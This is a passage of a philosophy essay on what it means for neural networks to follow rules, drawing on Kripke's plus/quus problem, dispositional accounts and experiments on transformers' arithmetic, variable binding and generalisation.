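The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks it to accept C, which states that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles adds D, which states that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the Tortoise accepts that too. Months later, Achilles has written down about a thousand such statements and is no closer to Z. Each statement is another premise, and the Tortoise still has to draw the conclusion from the premises.

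Wright (2012), in *Replies Part I*, extends the problem from logic to rules in general, using castling in chess. The rule permits castling if the king and rook have not moved, the squares between them are empty, and some other conditions hold. A player who never castles conforms to this rule without following it, and may never have heard of it. To follow it, a player seemingly must reason from the rule and the position on the board to the conclusion "I may castle now". If reasoning consists in following rules of inference, the player must first apply one of those, which requires more reasoning, and so on without end. Since people do castle, some step in this argument must be wrong. Wright thinks the most likely mistake is the assumption that inference always consists in following a rule. The philosopher Paul Boghossian tentatively suggests that applying a rule need not involve inference.

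Wittgenstein had made the related point that if we need an interpretation to know what a rule requires, we will need another to know what that interpretation requires. He concludes in section 201 of the *Philosophical Investigations* that there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, and that this grasp shows in what we call following the rule, or going against it, in actual cases.

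The regress proves that some rules must work without being consulted. Even the Danish boys, who may recall a rule about verbs, must at some point recognise a verb without consulting a rule. Guidance in Quine's sense therefore always depends partly on abilities that no stated rule guides.

The regress argument does not prove that systems never represent rules. An ordinary computer stores its program, and the regress stops at circuits that carry out the instructions without using any others. Pylyshyn thought that minds also combine represented rules with processes that work without them. Early vision works as if it assumed that light usually comes from above, although nobody thinks it uses a stored statement of that assumption. Sherlock Holmes, by contrast, explicitly uses his beliefs about crime when he examines a clue. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a particular network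 represents a rule, as a chatbot might when a user types one into the prompt.

### From success to internalisation

Researchers who test networks often move from fitting to guiding without noticing. Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022), in *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, set out the inference they had in mind:

- P1: Rule R describes task T.
- P2: Model M succeeds in T.
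- Conclusion: M has internalised R.

The conclusion does not follow. It needs another premise:

- P3: M would fail in T without internalising R.

P1 and P2 establish only that the model's behaviour fits the rule. We also need P3 to conclude that the rule guides the model, but researchers seldom had evidence for P3 because they did not know how well a network could do by other means. Withholding some examples from training helps a little. The transformer that added modulo 59 got nearly all the withheld pairs right, so it can't have been relying on a table of the sums it had seen, but this excludes only one alternative to the rule.

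Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues were interested in rules that do not mention particular inputs. "Map a to a and b to b" does mention them, while "map any input to itself" does not, even if a and b are the only inputs there are. They tested T5, a transformer that reads one text and produces another, on four tasks with strings of letters:

- Copying or reversing a string, depending on whether the word "copy" or "reverse" came first.
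- Deciding whether the second of two strings was a copy or a reversal of the first.
- Deciding whether a string was a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same in both directions.
- Deciding whether any letter occurred more than once.

They divided the letters into two sets of ten. In the simpler test, they trained the model further on strings from one set and tested it on the other. In the harder one, which they called a vocabulary flip, the letters in a string were enough to determine the answer during training. For example, all the palindromes used letters from the first set and all the other strings used letters from the second. A rule about palindromes and a rule about which letters appeared therefore fitted the training examples equally well. In the test, they swapped the sets, so the two rules gave opposite answers. They also ran versions in which each training example had a 1% or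 10% chance of breaking the link between letters and answers.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the two kinds of case in each task:

| Task | New letters | Flip | Flip, 1% mixed | Flip, 10% mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy / reverse | 100 / 97 | 75 / 72 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 99 |
| Detect copy / reversal | 100 / 88 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 94 | 100 / 100 |
| Palindrome / not | 100 / 90 | 7 / 0 | 9 / 2 | 90 / 91 |
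| Repetition / none | 96 / 100 | 8 / 10 | 27 / 12 | 30 / 10 |

Guessing would score about 50% on the last three tasks. T5's near-zero scores after the flip suggest that it had learned to rely on the letters, which now indicated the wrong answer every time. A few counterexamples in training corrected this for two of the tasks, but not for repetition.

The flip works because the competing rules are equivalent only on the training examples. It can't distinguish rules that agree on every possible input, and it doesn't show how a model succeeds. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues therefore thought that even the high scores on new letters were inconclusive. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. Suppose one letter is (0, 1) and another is (1, 0). A network that has learned from the first letter alone to compare 0 with 0 and 1 with 1 can also tell that two copies of the second are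 the same. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues counted this as an alternative to having the abstract rule, but one could equally describe it as a way of having the rule. Pinker and Prince, for instance, took their copying network to follow its rule exactly, although nothing in it stood for inputs in general. The disagreement is partly about how much "internalised" requires.

T5 did much better at copying and reversing strings than at classifying them, and Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues proposed an explanation. A classic symbolic machine has a memory and a separate processor that reads from it and writes to it. When T5 copies a string, it produces one letter at a time. At each step it can attend to a position in the input and write whatever letter is there. The text then serves as the memory and the model as the processor, so the whole arrangement may be symbolic even if the model alone is not. In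 classification, the model has to do everything internally before giving a single answer. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the words "copy" and "reverse" identified the task and remained reliable after the flip, whereas the classification tasks had no such label.

### Evidence from inside networks since 2022

T5 is far weaker than current language models, so these experiments are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of ability. Any argument based on success alone still lacks the same premise. But researchers have since looked inside networks and found some of the mechanisms that Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues could not establish from the outputs alone.

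Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on programs with 16 assignments followed by a question. A program might contain the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, scattered among irrelevant ones, and end with a question about the value of z. The answer is 8, which the network can find by following the chain from z to q to b. At first the network learned only to answer with a digit and was right about 12% of the time. Then it began to pick digits from the first two lines, which raised its accuracy to 56%. Eventually it exceeded 99.9% on programs it had not seen.

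To find out how, Wu and colleagues used a causal intervention. They ran the network on a second program that differed only in the digit at the end of the chain, such as 3 instead of 8. They then copied the internal activity at one point from this run into the original run. If the answer changed from 8 to 3, that point was carrying the digit. In many programs, particular attention mechanisms moved the digit along the chain from one assignment to the next. Wu and colleagues concluded that the network uses the running list of numbers it keeps for each token as a memory with addresses. So the separation between memory and processing can arise inside a transformer as well as between a transformer and its text.

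Evidence also comes from a large model trained on ordinary text. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that when Llama3-70B picks up abstract patterns, attention mechanisms in its early layers convert tokens into variables according to how the tokens relate to one another. Mechanisms in the middle layers predict the next variable, and later ones retrieve the token that belongs to it. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) also presents experimental evidence that transformers can bind roles to the items that fill them.

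None of this shows that a network contains a statement of the rule it follows. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the network stored the digits, but the interventions did not uncover a stored instruction to follow the chain. The network's organisation moves the digits along, much as a processor's circuits carry out instructions without containing a description of how to do so. The network also used more than one mechanism to produce its answers. When the answer was on the first line and the chain had at least two steps, the digit went almost directly to the end of the program, by a shortcut that had survived from the earlier stage of training. The network's answers fit the rule "follow the chain" almost perfectly, but in those programs they were guided by this simpler mechanism.

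## Rules as dispositions, and the problem of mistakes

We can learn from causal evidence how a network arrives at its outputs, but not which outputs are mistakes. To identify mistakes, we need to know which rule to hold the network to, and its past outputs always fit several rules. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) describes a network that sorts pictures into cats and dogs. The network may conform equally well to two rules: that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, or that slitted pupils mean cat and round pupils mean dog.

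We can tell these two rules apart by showing the network a cat with floppy ears and slitted pupils. The network is disposed to respond to such a picture in a certain way, whether or not anyone runs the test. Dispositions are therefore a natural choice for the property P in the deflationary schema. The best-known argument against this choice comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

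### Plus and quus

Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that she has always used "plus" for a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her earlier sums used numbers below 57, where the two functions agree. If she meant quus, she should have answered 5, and 125 is a mistake.

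The sceptic grants that 68 plus 57 is 125 and that the woman remembers her past correctly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, the sceptic even grants her knowledge of every fact about her past behaviour and her own mind. The challenge is to say which of those facts makes it true that she meant plus. Kripke calls the quus hypothesis "absolutely wild", but it is logically possible, so some fact ought to rule it out.

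She might reply that she learned a general law rather than a list of sums. Addition obeys the law x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1 for all numbers, and quus breaks it, because 1 quus 56 is 57 but 1 quus 57 is 5. The sceptic can then ask what she meant by "all numbers", since she has applied those words to only finitely many cases too. Adding a second law to interpret the first starts the same kind of regress as the Tortoise's premises.

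The dispositional answer is that she meant plus because she would have said 125 if anyone had asked. That claim is partly a guess when it is about a person, but it can be checked when it is about a network. Developers usually freeze the weights when training ends, and from then on the probabilities the network computes depend only on its input. Anyone who has the weights can enter "68 + 57" and see whether the answer is 125 or 5. Kripke had three objections to the dispositional answer, and a frozen network is a good case for testing them because we can find out so much about its dispositions.

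### Dispositions are finite

Some numbers are so long that the woman would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. We can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Her dispositions then fit both functions equally well.

Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions are unlimited in a similar way. A glass is disposed to break if someone strikes it on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. We might likewise say that the woman would give the sum of two enormous numbers if her dispositions for small numbers could operate on them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, Paul Boghossian answered that the glass would still be the same sort of glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas the woman might need a brain the size of the universe to add the enormous numbers. With such a brain she would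 also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean she has the potential to become world champion.

The objection does not apply to the small transformer that adds modulo 59, because a computer can run the transformer on every pair of inputs it accepts. No untested pair remains on which a quus-like function could give a different answer.

A language model is a harder case because its input is the whole text so far. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, imagine a model that gives 4 for 2 + 2 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it gives 5. Such a model has a separate disposition for each text in which "2 + 2" could occur. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and room for 1,000 of them, it has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs of full length. We can compute its response to any of these, but not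 to all of them. This limits only what we can find out, since the model still has a definite disposition for each input. The example is therefore a problem for anyone who trusts the model on the basis of past tests, which is how Tanswell and Berg use it, but it doesn't count against the claim that the model's dispositions determine a function.

The dispute about Alpha Centauri also arises for texts longer than a model accepts. Some networks store a separate set of weights for each position in the text, up to a limit, so nobody can run the same network on a longer text without first making up more weights. Other networks calculate positions from a formula, which also yields values for longer texts. Until memory runs out, their builders can run them past the usual limit without changing them, much as one could strike the same glass somewhere else. Whether a network has dispositions for very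 long numbers can therefore depend on an engineering detail.

A deflationist can accept this. If P covers only the inputs a system can take, the system follows a rule for those inputs, and there is no further fact about whether it follows plus or some function that differs from plus only on inputs the system cannot take. Accepting this means giving up the ordinary belief that people mean addition without any upper limit, which is a serious loss in an account of human meaning. The loss seems small for a network, since nothing the network ever does depends on inputs it cannot take.

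### Dispositions include mistakes

Kripke's objection about error applies even when the range is small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone, Smith, who always forgets to carry and so gives 28 for 19 + 19. We want to say that she means addition and makes a mistake. But if her dispositions determine what she means, she means a function that leaves out carrying, and 28 is that function's correct value for 19 + 19.

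The transformer trained by Exoo and colleagues raises the same problem, because it got about six of the withheld pairs wrong. We could say that it adds modulo 59 and makes a few mistakes, or that it flawlessly computes a function g, which equals the sum modulo 59 except on those pairs. Even if we knew what the network would do with every input it accepts, both descriptions would remain available, and if anything g fits its behavior better.

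The usual reply is that only dispositions under ideal conditions count. Jared Warren has developed this reply in detail. On his view, a person means addition if she is stably disposed to give the sum in the great majority of normal situations, which exclude conditions such as drunkenness, exhaustion and the influence of mind-altering drugs. He specifies these conditions without appealing to meaning or correctness, so the account is not circular.

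For a network, normal situations would presumably exclude faulty chips, garbled inputs and perhaps the random choice of tokens. These exclusions don't rule out the six wrong answers, because the network gives them when everything is working as designed. Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, explains Warren's "stably" as requiring that the answer stay the same on rechecking. This requirement doesn't rule them out either, because a frozen network that always outputs its most probable token repeats a wrong answer as reliably as a right one.

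Handfield and Bird argue more generally against this kind of reply in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*. Defenders of dispositions had suggested that people are disposed to follow the rule but other factors sometimes mask this disposition, as packing material masks the fragility of a glass. Handfield and Bird object that at least some of these factors are relatively permanent features of the person. In the network, the weights that produce the six wrong answers are as permanent as the others, and most of them probably help produce right answers too. Andrea Guardo asks why the dispositions that avoid mistakes should determine the rule when the wider set, which includes the mistakes, does not. Reiland thinks this question may always have been what gave the problem of error its force.

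Kripke extended the argument to machines, and Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, sets out a 1984 lecture in which he discussed it. Buechner (2012) points out in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* that physical computers can malfunction, so they realise their abstract programs only imperfectly. Suppose a computer outputs 5 for a sum larger than any it has done before. Feser (2012) explains in *kripke contra computationalism* that whether this is a malfunction of an adding machine depends on which program the machine is running, and that is what is in question.

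This problem has a partial answer for networks. A file of weights, together with the published design, defines a mathematical function, and engineers can check whether a particular chip computed it properly. If cosmic radiation flips a bit and the output changes, they can identify a fault without asking whether the network was supposed to add. But this standard applies only to the hardware, so all six wrong answers count as correct, because the chip computed exactly what the weights require.

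Another way to choose between addition and g is to prefer the simpler function. Addition modulo 59 has a short definition, and the definition of g adds a list of exceptions to it. David Lewis made a similar suggestion about quus in 1983. He held that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, that quadding means doing something different, and that this difference between the functions is objective. Boghossian objected that he could see no notion of naturalness that applies to both physical properties, such as electric charge, and mathematical functions. Kripke and others also objected that people know what they mean by "plus" without working out which hypothesis about themselves is simplest.

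The objection about self-knowledge does not matter for networks, since nobody requires a network to know which function it computes. Researchers can compare hypotheses from the outside, as they do with any other physical system. Simplicity is therefore a fair reason to describe the transformer as adding with a few exceptions. But the simplest description isn't always the one we want. Adding without carrying is at least as simple as ordinary addition, so by this test Smith follows a rule for adding without carrying and makes no mistakes. That may be the best description of how she behaves. If we still say that she gets 19 + 19 wrong, we are holding her to a rule that doesn't describe her behaviour.

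### What a system would do and what it should do

Kripke's remaining objection is that dispositions are the wrong kind of fact. If the woman means addition, it follows that she should answer 125, but not that she will, because she may be tired or careless. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, turns this into a test for any theory of meaning. We must be able to read off a word's correct use from whatever gives the word its meaning. A disposition seems to fail the test, because people can be disposed to use words incorrectly.

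"Should" has a stronger and a weaker reading here. On the stronger reading, meaning something by a word places the speaker under an obligation. Many philosophers, including Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, deny this and hold that meaning only determines which uses are correct. If "green" means green, it is true of grass and false of ripe tomatoes. Anyone who wants to speak the truth then has a reason not to call ripe tomatoes green, but the reason comes from that desire. Daniel Whiting and others defend the stronger reading.

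A deflationist has good reason to side with the critics. On their view, calling 12 an incorrect answer to 40 + 30 only means that the rule gives a different value, which requires no irreducible fact about what ought to happen. But this doesn't fully answer Boghossian, who takes the normativity of meaning to be only the familiar fact that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use. We still need to explain why addition, and not g, determines which of the network's answers are correct. Without the talk of obligation, the third objection is mostly the problem of error again.

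Dispositional accounts also face the demand that a rule guide the person who follows it and justify what she does from her own point of view. Reiland accepts that dispositions cannot meet this demand, since they determine only what we will do. But he thinks it applies to the intentional use of language, not to representation in general, because intentional action already depends on representation. If a network's outputs are not intentional actions, the demand doesn't apply to them, and in this respect a dispositional account is easier to defend for networks than for people.

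Paul Horwich's theory of meaning tries to explain correctness in terms of regularities of use. *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI* (Janović and Babič, 2026) sets out the theory and applies it to chatbots. According to Horwich, a word gets its meaning from an ideal law stating which sentences containing it speakers accept, and in which circumstances. "Red", for example, owes its meaning partly to our tendency to accept "That is red" when we look at red surfaces. The law is ideal like the gas laws, which describe how a gas would behave without disturbances. Speakers follow it implicitly if it governs what they do, even if they couldn't state it. The law contains no "ought", but it can support one, just as a plain description of an act can support a moral judgement about it. People feel they ought to conform because doing so helps them communicate.

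Janović and Babič find that a language model nearly satisfies this account, because training builds the statistically typical use of words into it. They hesitate over another feature Horwich considered, self-correction, because they argue that a chatbot revises an answer only if a user prompts it to. By 2026 this generalisation was doubtful, since models that write out their reasoning often change an earlier step unprompted. Horwich doubted whether self-correction was necessary for following a rule.

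The harder problem is to justify the idealisation. Physicists can say what disturbs a gas, such as attraction between its molecules, without defining a disturbance as whatever makes the law fail. Horwich's theory needs a similarly independent account of what disturbs a network. If one mechanism produced nearly all the transformer's answers and a separate, identifiable process interfered with it in six cases, it would be reasonable to treat addition as the law and those cases as deviations. But a list of outputs can't show whether the network is organised that way.

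In the solution he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke gives up the search for a fact about the individual. We may say that Jones means addition by "plus" when his answers agree with the community's in enough cases, especially simple ones, and his errors are not too bizarre. By this test, we can tolerate "slept" as the past tense of "slip", but the 1986 network's "membled" for "mail" is evidence that it was not doing what English speakers do.

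This describes well how people decide whom to trust with sums, but it answers the sceptic less well. A community has also added only finitely many numbers, so the sceptic can ask what makes it a community of adders rather than quadders. Tanswell and Berg add that agreement among people depends on shared biology and culture and long experience of one another. Models have none of this, so we have less reason to expect them to extend a pattern as we would. Their argument is strongest against models whose errors are strange and unpredictable, and much of their evidence concerns GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

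### Where the standard comes from

Two copies of the transformer with identical weights could be put to different uses. Suppose a research group uses one to add modulo 59, and a company sells the other as an ordinary calculator. Both give 11 for 40 + 30, which is correct for the research group's copy but a mistake for the company's, although the two have all the same dispositions. So even complete knowledge of a network's dispositions isn't enough to determine which of its outputs are mistakes. The standard has to come from somewhere else, plausibly from the objective used in training, the practice of the people who use the network, or the intention of its designers.

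The table shows how they apply to the research group's transformer and to a language model.

| Output | Training objective | Users' practice | Designers' intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer gives 11 for 40 + 30, a pair used in training | Correct | Wrong by ordinary arithmetic | Correct |
| The transformer gives 5 for 1 + 3, a withheld pair | No verdict | Wrong | Wrong |
| A language model repeats an error that is common in its training text | Correct | Wrong | Depends on what the model is for |

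The training objective is attractive because it is explicit and helped produce the weights. Many philosophers define a thing's function by its history, so that a heart that doesn't pump is defective because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping. Training could play the same role for networks as natural selection does for hearts. But the calculation that set the transformer's weights never used the withheld pairs, so it gives no reason to call 5 a mistake for 1 + 3. The researchers wanted the transformer to do well on every pair, but that goal was not part of the calculation. The objective also gives the wrong result for language models, because it rewards them for predicting errors that people often make.

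Designers' intentions do cover the withheld pairs. *Computational Intention* distinguishes the content of a specification from the act of taking something as a specification. For example, the definition of the greatest common divisor states when one number is the greatest common divisor of two others. By itself, this is mathematics, which no computer can violate. It becomes a standard when somebody decides that a program is supposed to satisfy it. This account fits the transformer very well but fits a language model less well, because the language model's developers had no detailed specification of English grammar or of most other things the model does.

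For language models, users' practice covers far more cases. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that a model's words can be meaningful because they depend on a linguistic system that already existed, even if the model has no mental states that give them meaning. If so, the plus sign in a chatbot's answer means what it does in our arithmetic, and 5 is the wrong answer to 68 + 57 whatever the model's weights. But practice can't be the only standard, because people can build a network for a new purpose, such as arithmetic modulo 59, before anyone has a practice of using it.

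The best choice therefore depends on the network. Designers' intentions settle most cases for a network built to do one task, and speakers' practice settles most cases for a language model. Both are facts about people, and neither is a rule-entity inside the network or attached to it. This helps the deflationary account of networks, but Kripke's sceptic will ask what makes it true that the researchers intended addition and not quaddition. If the only answer were an irreducible fact about their minds, the deflationist would have removed such facts from networks only by relying on them in people.

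### Addition beyond the training range

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, use Kripke's argument to criticise how researchers test language models. They compare the finite training data to the woman's past sums. Success on new examples only adds to that record, so it can't establish that the model has acquired the rule. They reply to the dispositional answer by asking how anyone knows that the disposition is for plus and not for quus. They accept that a community's practice may determine which extension is correct, but point out that the practice doesn't show what capacity produces that extension.

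Six small language models were each trained further on 50,000 sums and tested on longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. In one condition, the models handled the sums as ordinary text. In the other, the three smallest models had a special encoding for each number and a separate component that produced the answer digit by digit from the right, while the other three had numerical information added to their ordinary tokens. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of correct answers for numbers within the training range, then for numbers one or two digits longer, then three or four digits longer.

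| Model | Longest numbers in training | Ordinary text | With numerical structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2 / 0 / 0 | 99.5 / 58.3 / 1.4 |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 59.0 / 1.5 |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7 / 15.9 / 0 | 99.3 / 59.3 / 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4 / 0.1 / 0 | 97.7 / 26.7 / 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1 / 0 / 0 | 98.5 / 73.4 / 10.4 |
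| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6 / 13.6 / 2.3 | 99.1 / 33.6 / 8.2 |

Another change helped more with the longest numbers. When Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B labels showing which column each digit belonged to, the model got 34.2% of the sums right with numbers three or four digits longer than any in training. The labels contained no instructions for carrying.

Kripke's argument about plus and quus applies just as much to a calculator that has never failed, so it gives no basis for predicting where a system will fail. Barman and colleagues nevertheless take the collapse to be what the problem predicts. The sceptic asks what makes one continuation correct, and the experiment doesn't answer that by showing which continuation these models produced. The effect of the column labels suggests that the models' output depends heavily on how they represent positions. Barman and colleagues acknowledge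 that the test combines two abilities, representing longer numerals and applying the procedure to them.

The results still help a dispositional account by showing how far each disposition extends. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on ordinary text, has something close to a disposition to add numbers of up to 15 digits, but no such disposition for 16-digit numbers. We can call its answers for 16-digit numbers mistakes only by appealing to what its trainers wanted or to ordinary arithmetic.

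### Having a formula and applying it

Barman and colleagues propose that tests should look for abstraction, the ability to replace particular values with variables and apply the result to new cases. They took 214 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems in words, and paired each with a new problem that had the same structure. In one, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to produce the formula

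f(a, b, c, d) = (a − b − c) × d

In the paired problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and another 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The model receives its own formula and the new values, and should get (347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 3,485. For comparison, the researchers also had it solve this problem directly.

They tested ten models:

- Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B
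- Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen2.5-0.5B
- OLMo-2-32B
- SmolLM2-360M and SmolLM2-135M

All ten are open models from 2024 and 2025, and even the largest are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. The researchers also turned off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning. The scores therefore don't show the limits of what the strongest current systems can do.

Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved almost the same share of the second problems directly, 91.6% and 90.2%. When they had to apply their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%. A test of final answers alone would have missed most of this difference. The researchers then made the numbers larger, so that the largest value in each problem had 13 digits. The scores for applying the formula fell as follows:

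| Model | Original numbers | 13-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 86.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.3% | 2.3% |

OLMo-2-32B produced the right formula about 78% of the time but got no answers right with the larger numbers. Qwen3-32B produced the right formula for 191 problems. It answered 181 of them correctly with the original numbers but only 90 with the larger ones.

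Much of this decline probably comes from the difficulty of long arithmetic. Qwen3-32B scored 45.3% on the larger numbers when it received the same labelled values without a formula, about the same as when it had the formula. The experiment is still a clear case of a system that can state a rule but fail to apply it, as a pupil can.

The opposite also happened in another test, where Barman and colleagues gave the models a written procedure for column addition and told them to record every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote 0 as the new digit at every step, finished with a record that implied 100,000, and then gave the correct answer, 96,460. On this sum, the model made no mistake in the end if we judge it by addition, but several if we judge it by the procedure in the prompt. Across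 the test, its answers usually fitted addition, and the written procedure evidently did not guide them.

### A mathematical version of "going on in the same way"

David Lewis's reply to the sceptic relied on the idea that only some continuations go on in the same way. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (Lewis, Ghani and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea exact for functions that turn one list into another. It begins with quus, then turns to a similar question about reversing a list. If a function turns [2, 3] into [3, 2], why should we expect it to turn [2, 4, 3] into [3, 4, 2] rather than leave it unchanged?

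Their answer uses two operations. A filter removes every element that fails some condition. Keeping only the even numbers, for instance, turns [1, 2, 3] into [2]. A map replaces each element by applying the same function to it, so adding 1 turns [1, 2, 3] into [2, 3, 4]. A list function f is filter-equivariant if, for every filter and every list, filtering first makes no difference to the result:

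f(filter(list)) = filter(f(list))

It is map-equivariant if the same holds for every map.

Suppose that f has both properties, and that all we know about its outputs is that f[2, 3] = [3, 2]. We can then work out f[2, 4, 3]:

1. Filtering [2, 3] down to [2] shows that f[2] = [2]. Since f is map-equivariant, it also leaves [3] and [4] alone, so each of the three numbers must appear exactly once in f[2, 4, 3].
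2. A map that changes 3 to 4 turns f[2, 3] = [3, 2] into f[2, 4] = [4, 2]. One that changes 2 to 4 turns it into f[4, 3] = [3, 4].
3. Removing 4 from f[2, 4, 3] must leave f[2, 3], which is [3, 2]. So 3 comes before 2.
4. Removing 3 must leave f[2, 4], which is [4, 2]. So 4 comes before 2.
5. Removing 2 must leave f[4, 3], which is [3, 4]. So 3 comes before 4.

Only [3, 4, 2] satisfies all of this. The quus-like output [2, 4, 3] fails at step 3, because removing 4 from it leaves [2, 3]. The same reasoning works for lists of any length. Lewis and colleagues prove that only two functions with both properties keep each element exactly once, the one that reverses every list and the one that changes nothing. Infinitely many functions agree with the example, but the two conditions make that single example enough to identify the function.

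Sorting a list in numerical order is filter-equivariant but not map-equivariant, since it depends on which numbers the list contains. Determining it therefore takes more examples. Lewis and colleagues prove that, for any filter-equivariant function, the outputs for shorter lists that each have only two different elements determine the output for a longer one. If f[2, 1, 2] = [1, 2, 2], f[3, 2, 2] = [2, 2, 3] and f[3, 1] = [1, 3], then f[3, 2, 1, 2] must be [1, 2, 2, 3].

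Many sensible rules are not filter equivariant. For example, one function repeats the first element once, the second twice and the third three times, so that [3, 7, 5] becomes [3, 7, 7, 5, 5, 5]. The pattern is easy to continue, but removing the 3 before applying the function gives [7, 5, 5], while removing it afterwards gives [7, 7, 5, 5, 5]. Filter equivariance is therefore one way of going on in the same way, not a definition of it.

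Lewis and colleagues don't claim to have answered Kripke, and they note that the sceptic could question their symmetries too. The conditions cover every filter and every list, so no finite set of tests can prove that a network satisfies them. But together with one example, the conditions specify a property P that the deflationary schema needs. P amounts to reversing lists, but its specification doesn't mention reversal or assume which outputs are correct.

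Researchers could also use the conditions to look for errors in a frozen network without an answer key, by checking whether filtering a list before the network processes it gives the same result as filtering the output. If a network turned [2, 3] into [3, 2] but left [2, 4, 3] unchanged, at least one of those outputs would break the pattern, but the mismatch alone wouldn't show which. If the network reversed thousands of other lists, we would have a reason to think the output for [2, 4, 3] was the error, but no reason to think that anyone wanted the lists reversed.

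## Tacit rules as shared causes inside the system

Some philosophers say that a system follows a rule tacitly if the rule isn't stated anywhere in the system, but a single internal cause that matches the rule operates in every case the rule covers. On this view, a device that produces its answers through a single process follows a rule, but a look-up table that gives all the same answers does not.

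Tacit rules lie between rules that a system's behavior merely fits and rules that the system explicitly stores and follows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist rounding a corner, whose movements fit complicated equations that she need not know. A computer, by contrast, may store a program and execute it line by line. Quine doubted that there was a clear middle case between merely fitting a rule and being guided by one that the agent can state. A tacit rule would be such a case, because attributing one to a system means claiming that several of its outputs have a common cause, which experiments can test.

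### Ten names and ten predicates

Gareth Evans worked out the idea in 1981 with a toy language, which Wright (1986) examines in detail in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* The language has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences. If a refers to John and F means "is bald", then Fa is true if and only if John is bald.

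A theory of meaning for the language must yield a statement like that for every sentence. The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes three that do:

- Theory 1 has 100 axioms, one for each sentence.
- Theory 2 has 21 axioms. Ten give the references of the names, ten give the meanings of the predicates, and the last states that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate is true of the thing its name refers to.
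- Theory 3 has 20 axioms. It drops the combining axiom and builds the combination into each predicate. For example, F joined to any name gives a sentence that is true if and only if the thing named is bald.

The theories agree on all 100 sentences, so if one of them fits a speaker, they all do. Evans proposed reading them as claims about what causes the speaker's understanding. On his definition, a speaker tacitly knows that the name *a* refers to John if and only if she has a certain disposition. Whenever she hears *a* joined to a predicate she tacitly understands, she judges that the sentence is true if and only if John is as the predicate describes.

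Evans used "disposition" to mean the underlying state that produces these judgements, not just the pattern they form. The speaker therefore has 100 such states according to Theory 1, but only 20 according to Theory 2, one for each word. Two of these 20 together explain her response to any one sentence, and each helps to explain her responses to ten sentences.

This difference has observable consequences. Ten well-chosen sentences can contain all twenty words, so a speaker with one state for each word might understand the other 90 sentences the first time she hears them. A speaker with one state for each sentence would have to learn all 100. If illness destroyed the first speaker's states for a and F, she would lose the 19 sentences that contain a, F or both.

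Evidence from learning and loss doesn't distinguish Theory 2 from Theory 3, because both have one state for each word. Martin Davies added evidence from how speakers revise their understanding. Suppose that joining a predicate to a name came to mean that the thing named lacks the property the predicate expresses. A speaker organised as Theory 2 describes could adjust with one change, but one organised as Theory 3 describes would need a change for every predicate.

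| Observation | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands new combinations of familiar words | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sentences lost when one state for a word or sentence fails | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Changes needed to revise what joining a predicate to a name means | 100 | 1 | 10 |

### When the pattern of loss misleads

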